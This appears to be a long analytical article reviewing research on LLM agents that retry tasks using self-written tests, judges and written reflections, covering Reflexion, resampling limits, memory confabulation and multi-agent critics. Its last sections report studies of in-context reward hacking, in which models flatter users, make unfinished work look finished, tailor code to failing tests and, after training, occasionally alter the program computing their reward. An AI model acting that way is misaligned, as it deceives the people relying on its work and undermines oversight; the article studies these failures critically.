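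A wrong test wastes a round and also pushes the agent toward a wrong program, because no correct program can pass it. This probably explains why detailed feedback did more harm than a bare verdict. The details include the wrong expected output, and a model that relies on it will change its program to match.

Chen and colleagues also claim that Reflexion checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them, whereas Shinn and colleagues describe using only tests the agent wrote itself at that step. If the claim is right, the hidden tests kept the agent from revising correct drafts, as the answer key did on HotPotQA, and the rise from 0.80 to 0.91 overstates what the agent could do on its own. The fall on MBPP would then have to come from different first drafts, because the agent would never have revised a correct one.

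### Whether false negatives are the lesser evil

Shinn and colleagues' preference for false negatives makes sense only if retries rarely break correct drafts, as the 100-draft example in the first section showed. With the 2025 results, we can put bounds on how often retries do this.

On HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tests accepted 84 correct and 4 incorrect programs among its 164 first drafts, and rejected 62 correct and 14 incorrect ones. After one round of revision with detailed feedback, Claude had 13 fewer correct programs than before. The false negatives (correct programs that the tests rejected) therefore led Claude to break at least 13 programs, and as many as 27 if it also repaired all 14 of the incorrect programs that were rejected. The false positives (incorrect programs that the tests accepted) could have prevented at most four repairs.

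The preference for false negatives looks better when the model is told only whether its program passed. GPT-4o's tests wrongly rejected 55 programs on HumanEval, yet after one round of feedback without details, it had just one fewer correct program. Although the round didn't improve its score, GPT-4o evidently kept most of its correct programs correct, much as Shinn and colleagues hoped.

How informative a rejection is depends on how hard the problems are. Chen and colleagues also used 450 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming competition problems. The four outcomes for GPT-4o's first drafts were as follows, as percentages of all problems.

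| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passed own tests | 54.3 | 52.4 | 13.6 |
| Right, failed own tests | 33.5 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| Wrong, passed own tests | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, failed own tests | 9.8 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| Share of passing programs that were right | 96 | 88 | 86 |
| Share of failing programs that were right | 77 | 62 | 38 |

(One sentence in the paper has false negatives outnumbering true ones on LiveCodeBench, but the chart behind these figures shows the reverse.)

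Passing the unit tests was good evidence that a program was correct on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a pass raised the chance that a program was correct from 46% to 86%. Failing was much weaker evidence that a program was wrong, and on HumanEval three-quarters of the programs that failed were correct. Sending the failing HumanEval programs back for repair therefore risks breaking many correct programs to fix a few wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, most programs that failed were wrong, and GPT-4o did improve there, from 46.0% to 49.1% correct, after two rounds of repair in which it was told only whether its programs had passed.

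The other three models didn't improve overall on LiveCodeBench, mostly because they lost ground on the easy problems. Llama 3 fell from 72.3% to 56.6% on those after one round of detailed feedback. The break-even condition in the first section predicts this, since most first drafts on easy problems are already right.

Models usually get test inputs right but often get the expected outputs wrong, so Chen and colleagues hid the expected outputs. The model saw a test input and the values of the program's variables after each block of code, and had to judge from those whether the program was doing what the problem asked.

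The results were better, though the gains were small. After two rounds, all four models had improved on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.4%, a gain of one problem, while Claude fell from 89.0% to 87.2%. On the extended version of MBPP, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points and Llama 3 lost 1.6. The method replaces a wrong test result with the model's own judgement, so it is limited by how well the model understands its own code.

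False negatives have one advantage over false positives that accuracy figures don't reflect. When tests wrongly reject a program, the agent can report that it has no working solution and a person can take a look, whereas a wrongly accepted program goes out as finished work.

### Resampling until the tests pass

In the simplest loop, called resampling, the model writes a program, runs the tests and, if the program fails, starts again from scratch without reflecting on the failure. Resampling had raised hopes that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one if it tried often enough. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that imperfect tests limit what resampling can achieve.

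Suppose right programs always pass. Let p be the chance that a program is right and f the false-positive rate. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

- The program is right and passes, with probability p.
- The program is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The program is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the model tries again.

The loop ends with one of the first two outcomes. Their ratio is the same on every try, so the chance that an accepted program is right is

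p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however many tries the model gets. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, that is 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%. More tries make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make what passes any better. This model would hand in a right program 20% of the time with one try, 58% with five and 69% with ten, and it would never get beyond 71%. With perfect tests, ten tries would give 89%.

So a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first try beats the weaker one, however many times the weaker one is resampled. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases of this. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the evaluator, and the extended sets, which contain many times more tests, to judge whether programs were correct. On both benchmarks, some models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling, because too many of the programs that passed the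 original tests were wrong.

The faulty programs that passed were often nearly correct. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program cut off their decimals before returning them. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues also found that these faulty programs followed style instructions, such as how to name variables, less well than correct ones did.

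In this study the tests accepted every correct program, partly because the researchers dropped the problems where a correct program failed (14 on HumanEval and 29 on MBPP). They considered false negatives, where the tests reject a correct program, less of a problem than false positives because the model can draw more samples. That is true if the tests never accept a wrong program, but otherwise false negatives also lower the ceiling on accuracy.

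Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If the tests accept a share t of right programs, the ceiling becomes

tp / (tp + (1 − p)f).

On HumanEval, the tests GPT-4o wrote rejected 38% of its own correct programs. With a rejection rate of 40%, t is 0.6 and the ceiling in the example drops from 71% to 60%, because each time the tests reject a correct program, an incorrect one gets another chance to pass.

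### Why late acceptances are worse

The calculation so far treats all tasks as equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a program accepted on a late try is less trustworthy than one accepted on the first.

In this example, a model attempts 1,000 tasks. It has a 50% chance of writing a correct program on half of them and no chance on the other half. The false-positive rate is 10%, and correct programs always pass. The table tracks the tasks still open at each try.

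| Try | Share of open tasks that are solvable | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Right share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 250 | 75 | 77% |
| 2 | 33% | 113 | 56 | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 51 | 46 | 53% |
| 4 | 11% | 23 | 39 | 37% |
| 5 | 6% | 10 | 34 | 23% |

The tests are the same on every try, but the mix of tasks changes. The solvable tasks leave the pool quickly, and by the fifth try 94% of the remaining tasks are unsolvable, so nearly any solution that passes is wrong.

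Stroebl and colleagues found a similar split, with most tasks either easy or hard for a given model and fewer in between. The effect can be large on other tasks too. Iyengar reports that a small Llama 3 model solved problems in a maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

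### How many tries are worth making

If a wrong program does no harm, there's no reason to stop retrying, since even the fifth try in the table adds ten correct programs. But buggy code that looks finished can cause damage, and then the later tries may do more harm than good.

Suppose a correct program scores 1, a wrong program that passes the tests scores −c, and submitting nothing scores 0. Another try raises the expected score only if the fraction of programs accepted on that try that are correct is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model in the table above should stop after three tries. With c = 2 the threshold is two-thirds, so the first try raises the expected score and the second leaves it unchanged. With c = 4 the threshold is 80%, and even the first try isn't worth making.

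Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and averaged the reward for each number of tries at costs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, treating computing as free. The best number of tries was often below ten. At a cost of 4 it was five or fewer for all four models, and at high enough costs it was zero.

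They also fitted a model with two levels of difficulty, like the one in the table. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 58% of problems were easy, with an 87% chance of success per try, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. The best number of tries was three or fewer for costs between 0.7 and 2, and zero at a cost of 10 for almost every language model they examined.

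These numbers depend heavily on the model and on how much harm a bug does. The share of wrong acceptances climbed steeply with more tries for the larger Llama 3.1 model but slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so many more tries were worthwhile with those models when a bug did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also don't claim to know how much harm a bug does in any actual project, and a developer with a person reviewing every program could reasonably allow more tries than one whose agent ships code directly.

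### What the 2026 study confirms and refines

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and also ran about 80,000 programs for competition problems against those problems' public tests. Iyengar confirmed the ceiling and proved that it holds for tests that both accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. With N tries and an average false-positive rate of f, accepting wrong programs lowers the success rate by at most N × f. So with a few tries and good tests, an agent does almost as well as it would with perfect tests, and it reaches the ceiling only when it tries many times.

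The study doesn't test the finding about the best number of tries. Iyengar counts a wrong submission and no submission equally as failures, so an extra try can never lower the expected score.

The two studies use different denominators, so their seemingly contradictory findings on false positives can both be right. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of accepted programs that were right, and report that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted, and reports that this rate rises with a model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this result as a replication.

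A model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than another model's, yet make up a smaller share of the programs the tests accept. Suppose, in round numbers, that GPT-4o gets 88% of programs right and Vicuna 10%. GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that, even though 31% of them pass, those that do make up only 4% of its accepted programs. Only 1.5% of Vicuna's wrong programs pass, but it writes so many that the share is 12%. The stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, such as a missed special case that a short list of tests doesn't cover.

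If someone upgrades the model inside an agent and keeps the old tests, the new model's output will be better on the whole, but the tests will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. When the evaluator gives a score, raising the pass mark can compensate. Iyengar reset the pass mark of 19 scoring models separately for each of two Llama models, so that right answers from both passed equally often. The stronger model's wrong answers were then no longer more likely to pass than the weaker model's. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no pass mark to raise, so someone has to write harder tests.

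Iyengar's results also show that the best balance between false positives and false negatives depended on how many tries the agent had. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a language model scored each proposed fix, and the agent submitted only fixes that scored above 0.5. With one try per bug, this filter cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes (false negatives) and the agent had nothing else to submit. The best policy was no filter with one try, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one from four tries on. With more tries, a false negative does less harm because the agent is more likely to produce another correct fix.

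Both studies assume that tries are independent, given the task. Tries in a loop like Reflexion's aren't, because each new draft responds to the last failure. Good feedback should raise p from one try to the next, which raises the ceiling. But an agent that sees which tests it failed can also patch its program to pass those particular tests, which raises f. Some agents even exploit the checker deliberately. Neither study measured which effect is larger.

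## Written reflections in a simulated household

On HotPotQA and in programming, an agent often went wrong because its evaluator had rejected a correct answer or correct code. An agent can also go wrong after an accurate verdict, because the verdict doesn't explain the failure. Reflexion's household experiments separate the two problems. A simulator reliably determines whether a task is complete, but the reflection model still has to work out what went wrong.

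### How Reflexion decides that an attempt has failed

ALFWorld is a set of simulated homes that an agent explores through text. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 6" and reads the result. If a command fails, the simulator replies "Nothing happens" and gives no reason. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion with GPT-3 on 134 tasks of six types, including finding a hidden spatula and chilling a tomato in the fridge.

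The simulator reports when a task is complete, but it doesn't report that an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that ends the attempt and calls for a reflection in either of two cases:

- The agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles.
- The agent takes more than 30 actions.

They also tried a language model in place of the rule. The rule can cut off a slow attempt that was about to succeed, but it can't mark an unfinished task as complete. After the reflection, the program resets the room and the agent starts again.

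With this rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. An agent without reflections got the same resets and fresh starts but stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Shinn and colleagues report a gap of 22 percentage points, which puts the agent without reflections at about 100 tasks. As on HotPotQA, the count of solved tasks is cumulative, so it can't fall. But both agents had the same chances to retry, so extra tries can't explain the gap.

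The contribution of the reflections is less clear. According to Shinn and colleagues, they helped in two ways. Sometimes the agent identified an early mistake and made a better plan. At other times the room had too many drawers and shelves to check in one trial, and the reflections helped the agent search it thoroughly over several. The second benefit doesn't require explaining the failure, so a plain list of where things are might have worked as well, but Shinn and colleagues didn't test one on ALFWorld.

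### The mug and the desk lamp

In one of their examples, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, which means picking up the mug and switching on the lamp while standing next to it. In the first trial, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug and began looking for a lamp, even though it had just seen one. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrongly concluded that it had found one there, and twice got the response "Nothing happens" when it tried to use it.

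According to the reflection, the agent failed because it looked for the mug first instead of the lamp. The reflection also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

The diagnosis was wrong, although Shinn and colleagues present the agent as recognising and correcting a planning error. In the successful trial the agent again took the mug first, and its stated plan was still to find the mug and then the lamp. Worked examples of the same type of task in two other agent designs, *ADaPT* (2023) and *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), also start with the object. The agent's real mistakes were walking away from the lamp and imagining another one on desk 2. The note was useful because it gave the lamp's location, and its bad advice did no harm because either order works when both objects are on the same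 desk.

### No improvement on WebShop

A reflection helps less when a failed attempt reveals no such fact. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent has to find and buy a product that meets a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues gave Reflexion 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

*Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. In ALFWorld, the agent can see its options in the text it receives. In an online store, it has to invent search queries, and search engines there often handle ambiguous ones badly. Wikipedia searches for HotPotQA don't need such precise queries because the articles are so varied.

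In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) later examined run logs that Shinn and colleagues published with their code. They looked at WebShop tasks where the agent kept writing much the same reflection. In 56% of those reflections, the agent described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without saying which size, colour or price requirement the item failed to meet.

### Notes about the wrong task

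*Honest Lying* focuses on a worse kind of reflection, one that gets the task itself wrong. Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation". In psychology, confabulation means mistaking something the mind has made up for something it has observed. They use the term for a false belief that an agent writes into memory and keeps acting on, even though the simulator restates the correct task at the start of every trial.

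A repetition rate was used to find agents that were stuck. It is the share of reflections after the first whose text is at least 85% similar to an earlier reflection on the same task. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy an earlier one, the rate is 0.75. A rate of 0.5 or more counts as "frozen".

The ALFWorld logs came from a run of GPT-3.5 with 15 trials. The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 environments, and 16 of those 50 were frozen. The frozen ones took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the rest. The correlation between repetition and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of that correlation is built into the measure, because an agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection and can't have repeated itself.

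Dixit and colleagues then checked whether the reflections named the task's object. In the 16 frozen environments, none of the 121 reflections did. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

Checking whether a reflection names the right object is a crude test of whether it is true. The mug-and-lamp reflection would pass despite its wrong diagnosis, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. An accurate note that a drawer was locked could fail if it didn't name the object.

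The result also needs confirming because it depends on matching the task files to the logs correctly. The researchers took each target object from the name of a task file. If the files were numbered differently from the logs, every reflection would seem to be about another task, even if it was accurate. The paper describes no check that would rule this out, and its figures are hard to reconcile. The trial counts for the 16 environments range from 2 to 14, which suggests that the agent eventually solved all of them, and it is hard to see how it could have done so while believing in the wrong task throughout. The paper also reports that none were solved within ten trials, although 12 of the counts are below ten. A fresh run of ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5 would help settle the matter, but the researchers re-ran these tasks only with a changed memory or a different model.

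One of those re-runs wiped the memory before every trial. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, though they had taken 7 and 8 trials in the logs. Dixit and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the stored reflections did harm. This evidence is weak because they had picked tasks on which the agent had done badly, and some of those would go better on a second run by chance. The other 14 tasks remained unsolved after ten trials, which they attribute to a lack of ability. Yet in the logs, the agent seems to have solved ten of those 14 within ten trials when it had its reflections.

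### Why repetition hardens a false belief

However common such notes are, Reflexion's design makes a false one hard to remove. In the code Shinn and colleagues released, the reflection model and the actor both read the last three plans, and a misleading plan stays among them until newer ones replace it.

Suppose the reflection model writes in its first reflection that the task involves a tomato. The actor looks for a tomato and fails. The model then reads a trajectory of the actor searching for a tomato and an earlier plan that mentions one, and the two seem to agree. The failure signal doesn't contradict them, since an agent that had the right goal but carried it out badly would also fail. The model therefore keeps the goal and changes a detail of the plan. After three failures, all three places in memory can hold the same claim, and they look like separate observations even though they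 all come from the first guess.

A small calculation shows how much copying can matter. Say that a fresh diagnosis is right with probability q, and that with probability c the reflection model repeats its previous diagnosis instead of making a fresh one. A wrong diagnosis then survives k more reflections with probability

(1 − (1 − c)q)^k.

With q = 0.5, a wrong diagnosis has a 12.5% chance of surviving three more reflections if there is no copying, and a 73% chance if c = 0.8.

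Selection makes this worse because a helpful reflection tends to end the loop, so the reflections still in memory after many trials are mostly unhelpful. Similarly, late acceptances in the programming case were less trustworthy because the solvable tasks were no longer in the pool.

### Replacing self-diagnosis with a record of what failed

Dixit and colleagues tried two remedies on the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks. The first required the reflection model to quote the exact action that failed and the simulator's response before giving a cause and a new plan. The second used a program to search the trajectory for repeated actions and commands that got the response "Nothing happens". The program added these failures to the reflection prompt, which also contained the task description and an instruction not to invent an interpretation. The researchers also ran ordinary Reflexion with a newer model,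 GPT-4o-mini.

| Set-up | Tasks solved within ten trials (of 16) | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs, GPT-3.5 | 0 (disputable, as above) | 0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, no memory | 2 | no reflections | no reflections |
| GPT-3.5, quoting the failed step | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by a program | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
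| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

Extracting the failures almost ended the repetition, but the agent solved only one more task than it did when its memory was erased. That task was again to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent had been following a search plan that didn't fit the room. After the program pointed out the command that wasn't working, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded.

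The rise from 0% to 86% is weak evidence for the value of extracting failures. The new prompt included the task and an instruction to name exact objects, so most reflections were bound to mention the right one. The prompt also included the previous plans, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote each reflection from the latest attempt alone.

GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but still failed on 14 tasks. It also made a new kind of mistake after writing its reflections as numbered lists of advice. In one environment, it entered planning text as commands for nine trials in a row and got "Nothing happens" each time.

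Dixit and colleagues found fewer frozen cases in programming, where a failing test shows the agent which input went wrong. Of the 23 HumanEval problems they examined, four were frozen (17%), compared with 16 of 50 on ALFWorld (32%) and 82% on WebShop. They argue that more detailed feedback prevents false diagnoses. That is plausible, but the difference between HumanEval and ALFWorld could easily be chance, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

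In one of the four problems, the agent had to write a search that finds a number by narrowing a range. In all nine of its reflections, the agent wrote that the program failed to update its upper and lower bounds, but it never identified the input that made the program run forever. The diagnosis may well have been correct, but it was too vague to help the agent fix the bug.

As a remedy, a program extracted the failing test and the type of error and put them into the reflection prompt. The agent named the error type in all 18 new reflections, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44. However, the entire drop came from two problems the agent happened to solve on its first attempt, before writing any reflections. On the other two problems, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The number of solved problems stayed at two out of four, because the agent solved one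 problem it had failed before and failed one it had solved.

### An invented specification, and whether more critics help

In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of a reflection that changes the task. They re-ran Reflexion on HumanEval, where one problem asks for a function called double_the_difference. Despite its name, the function must sum the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed first attempt, the reflection model stated that the function should double the difference of the elements, presumably because of the name. The agent rewrote its program to match, which took it further from the answer. The failure signal had been correct, and the original instructions were available throughout.

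Ozer and colleagues saw the same mistakes return across retries, such as identical faulty loops and off-by-one errors. They blamed the use of one model for every role, and proposed Multi-Agent Reflexion (MAR), which works as follows:

1. The actor makes an attempt, and the evaluator judges it as in ordinary Reflexion.
2. If the attempt fails, several critics each write a diagnosis. For programming, their roles are a senior engineer, a test engineer and a code reviewer. For HotPotQA, they include a sceptic and a logician.
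3. The critics debate their diagnoses for up to two rounds.
4. A judge model combines the debate into one reflection, which goes into the actor's memory.

All the roles use GPT-3.5, so the critics are really the same model with different instructions and may share its misunderstandings.

| GPT-3.5 | No reflections | Reflexion | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, exact match | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval, hidden tests | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

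(On HotPotQA, the first two scores are those of a ReAct agent at its fifth trial. On HumanEval, the score without reflections comes from a single attempt.)

The gain on HotPotQA is three questions out of 100, which could be chance. Ozer and colleagues partly blame the exact-match evaluator. In one case, the agent correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co", but the answer key had "Stone Brewing". The debate couldn't help because the attempt contained no mistake to find. By the fifth trial the agent was still searching for a different answer, and it ran out of time.

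The gain on HumanEval is larger, but the comparison is uneven because MAR had three trials per problem, while the researchers describe their Reflexion runs as having two. Reflexion's one retry raised accuracy from 67.1% to 76.4%, repairing about 28% of the failed programs. If a second retry had repaired the same share of the remaining failures, ordinary Reflexion would have reached about 83%, slightly above MAR. The second retry would probably have repaired a smaller share, since the easier problems would already be solved, so MAR's critics may have contributed something, but the experiment can't show how much.

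The increase in model calls is more certain. MAR needed about 300 to 400 calls per task, roughly three times as many as Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues didn't test Reflexion with the same number of calls. The evidence so far doesn't justify the extra calls, although critics from different model families would test the idea better.

### Which part of a reflection matters

Most of these studies judge a reflection by whether the next attempt succeeds, which can't distinguish a correct explanation from a lucky detail such as the lamp's location. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld, text adventure games and travel planning. Two language models annotated the important failures in each attempt, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

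The benchmark divides a reflection into three parts, which are detection (noticing that the attempt contains a failure worth addressing), localization (finding the steps where it occurred) and diagnosis (explaining its cause). Huang, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, two models from 2025. Both detected failures correctly in about 94% of attempts, but they got all three parts right less than 30% of the time. They failed most often at diagnosis.

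In a second test, the researchers checked whether agents learned from a failure. The agent first processed a recorded attempt containing one kind of mistake, sometimes followed by up to nine unrelated recordings. The researchers then placed it in another attempt, just before the point where the same kind of mistake had occurred, to see whether it avoided the mistake. For errors in single actions, such as ignoring a warning, they compared the results with how well the model had analysed the original failure.

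| Analysis of the original failure | Cases | Share that avoided the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% |
| Right steps, wrong diagnosis | 382 | about 21% |
| Wrong steps, or failure not noticed | about 2,560 | 39.6% |

(The middle row follows from the published totals, which combine it with the first.)

Detection alone did not predict avoidance, but this test had almost no power because the published rates imply that the models missed the failure in fewer than 20 of some 3,300 cases. Avoidance was lower overall when the models found the right steps (34.6%) than in the remaining cases (39.6%), and the table shows that the cases with a wrong diagnosis were responsible. Huang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that locating a failure without understanding it gives the agent no useful guidance and may mislead it.

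That explanation fits, but these are correlations. Some mistakes may be both easy to spot in a recording and hard to explain and avoid, which would produce the same pattern even if no reflections were misleading. The automatic rule used to measure avoidance, by deciding whether the agent had repeated a mistake, was also imperfect. It matched the verdict agreed on by a human and a language model in 88.6% of a sample of such errors.

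The mug-and-lamp reflection worked despite its wrong diagnosis because Reflexion returns the agent to the same room, where the lamp is still on desk 1. That fact would be useless in a different home. In one of the text adventures in *BenchTrace*, a detective game, an agent wrote that it should never enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home, which is no help in any other game. When the only recorded failure came from a different game, all six methods that learn from past attempts scored lower than an agent without memory.

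Reflexion helped little in these tests. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, it avoided the earlier mistake in 16.1% of cases, compared with 15.4% for an agent that kept no lessons. With GPT-4.1, it did slightly worse than the agent without lessons (16.5% against 18.5%). In 2023, the agent that solved 130 tasks retried each task in the same room, using notes on its own failures, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Two other methods, which select more carefully which past episodes to show the agent, avoided the earlier mistake in 27% to 36% of cases.

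## A judge and an author that are the same model

Developers often use an LLM to judge personal essays because no program can check their quality the way ALFWorld's simulator could check whether a task was complete. The judge may be the same model that writes the essay, with one prompt for writing and another for judging. Each round of criticism leads to a new draft.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores from a judge that is the same model as the author with those from human readers. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose far above the readers' over five rounds of revision. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because the judge's score rises within one conversation, without any training, while the quality stalls or falls.

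### Five rounds of editing college essays

The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Each essay went through this loop:

1. The judge reads the current draft, criticises it and suggests improvements. It gives scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and an overall score.
2. The author reads the criticism and the scores, and rewrites the essay.
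3. The new draft goes back to the judge, until the author has made five rewrites.

Both roles used the same written rubric, with two scored sample essays to show how strict to be. The researchers let each role see either one or three previous rounds of the dialogue. This made four combinations, and so 92 trajectories (23 × 4) each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The human scores came from 23 paid readers with humanities backgrounds, who used the same rubric. Each essay had three graders. No reader graded two drafts from the same trajectory, so none could give a draft credit for being a later version.

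GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then climbed well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. The effect was much weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were also too high, but both its scores and the readers' rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish that.

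For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric category in which the judge's and the readers' scores both kept rising. On depth, details and style, the readers' scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar has fairly definite rules, so the judge and the readers were presumably looking for the same thing. Depth and style are easier to fake, for instance with grander vocabulary.

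In one of the published examples, a student describes calling a practice for a choral speaking team and finding that most of the team hasn't come. The judge's feedback was to add more reflection and more vivid sensory description. GPT-3.5's first rewrite mostly paraphrased the original sentences, yet the judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8, and its feedback praised the vivid sensory descriptions. The second rewrite made the opening more dramatic (the rain became "torrential") and added two sentences at the end that stated the lesson about leadership.

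| Draft | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First rewrite | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rewrite | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third rewrite | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The third rewrite is word for word the same as the second, so its scores for depth and details fell only because the judge scored the same text differently. An author that acts on such scores will respond to criticism of a draft that the judge had just praised.

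### The same judge without the history

Pan and colleagues checked whether the judge was simply too generous to essays that a language model had edited. They gave it the drafts again, one at a time and without the dialogue, and its scores stayed close to the human readers' scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays about as the readers did, at least on average, and the inflation came from its taking part in the loop.

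The four combinations of visible history show which aspect of the loop mattered for GPT-3.5.

| Previous rounds the author saw | Previous rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge and human readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

A longer history widened the gap only when both roles saw the same one. In the last two rows, one role sees more of the dialogue than in the first row and neither sees less, yet the gap is smaller, so a long history alone is not enough to cause the inflation. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way, especially as the instructions that distinguish the roles become a smaller part of each prompt.

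Pan and colleagues also suggest that the author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But sharing a model isn't enough to inflate the scores, since the judge without the history was also the same model and its scores weren't inflated. Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a different model as judge, so we don't know whether sharing a model is necessary.

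The result about shared history is also less secure than the main one. Each combination had only 23 essays, so there may be a real gap that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment covers only one kind of writing and two models that are now old. Essay grading is also a matter of taste, and having three readers per essay averages out only some of their differences.

### When the agent can see its reward

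In the essay loop, the author received written criticism along with its scores. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied what an agent learns when the main feedback is the reward itself. It tested four OpenAI models from 2024 on tasks that earlier researchers had designed so that only dishonest behaviour earns a high reward. Some tasks reward flattering the user, and others reward making unfinished work look finished. This behaviour is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

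The procedure closely follows Reflexion. Each model receives its reward after each attempt, and its earlier attempts and reflections stay in the prompt. For comparison, the models also made single attempts without feedback.

On the task studied most closely, the models rarely gamed the task without feedback. GPT-4o-mini never did in about 10,000 single attempts, GPT-4o did in 0.2% of attempts, and o1-mini did in 1.1%. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of its runs, where a run is a series of attempts in one context. The rate for the other models rose as high as 97%. The more capable models found the dishonest solution more often and after fewer reflections.

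More attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's increase. With no cases in 10,240 attempts, its true rate for a single attempt is very probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce gaming in fewer than 0.3% of runs. The feedback must have changed what the model tried. It isn't clear which part of the feedback did this, because McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't test reflection with the reward hidden.

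This evaluator gives a false negative to every honest attempt. In its reflection, the model then has to explain a failure it could have avoided only by being dishonest. The result is a warning about evaluators that reject good work, but it applies less to most real tasks, which offer an honest way to score well. An agent that finds it has no need to look further. The prompt also drew the models' attention to the scoring by telling them they were being trained with rewards. Some attempts were also less deceptive than the rate suggests, because the model sometimes tried to finish the remaining work even though its instructions said it was too late.

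Reflection alone never led a model to alter the program that calculates its reward, the most serious form of gaming. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts it had reached through reflection. In two of three training runs, the trained model did alter the program, though very rarely. Three runs on single attempts never had this effect, but two of them stopped early for lack of successful examples, so the comparison is uneven.

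### A judge that drifts and an agent that learns the scorer

In both experiments, scores rose without the work getting better, but for different reasons. In the essay loop, the judge's standard changed during the dialogue, and the same model in a fresh session would have scored the last draft lower. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' tasks, the reward rule stayed the same, and the agent changed its behaviour to fit it.

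A developer can distinguish the two by having the same judge score the final output again in a fresh session. If the score drops, the judge had drifted. If it stays high but human review or an independent check contradicts it, the agent has found a weakness in the evaluator that persists across sessions.

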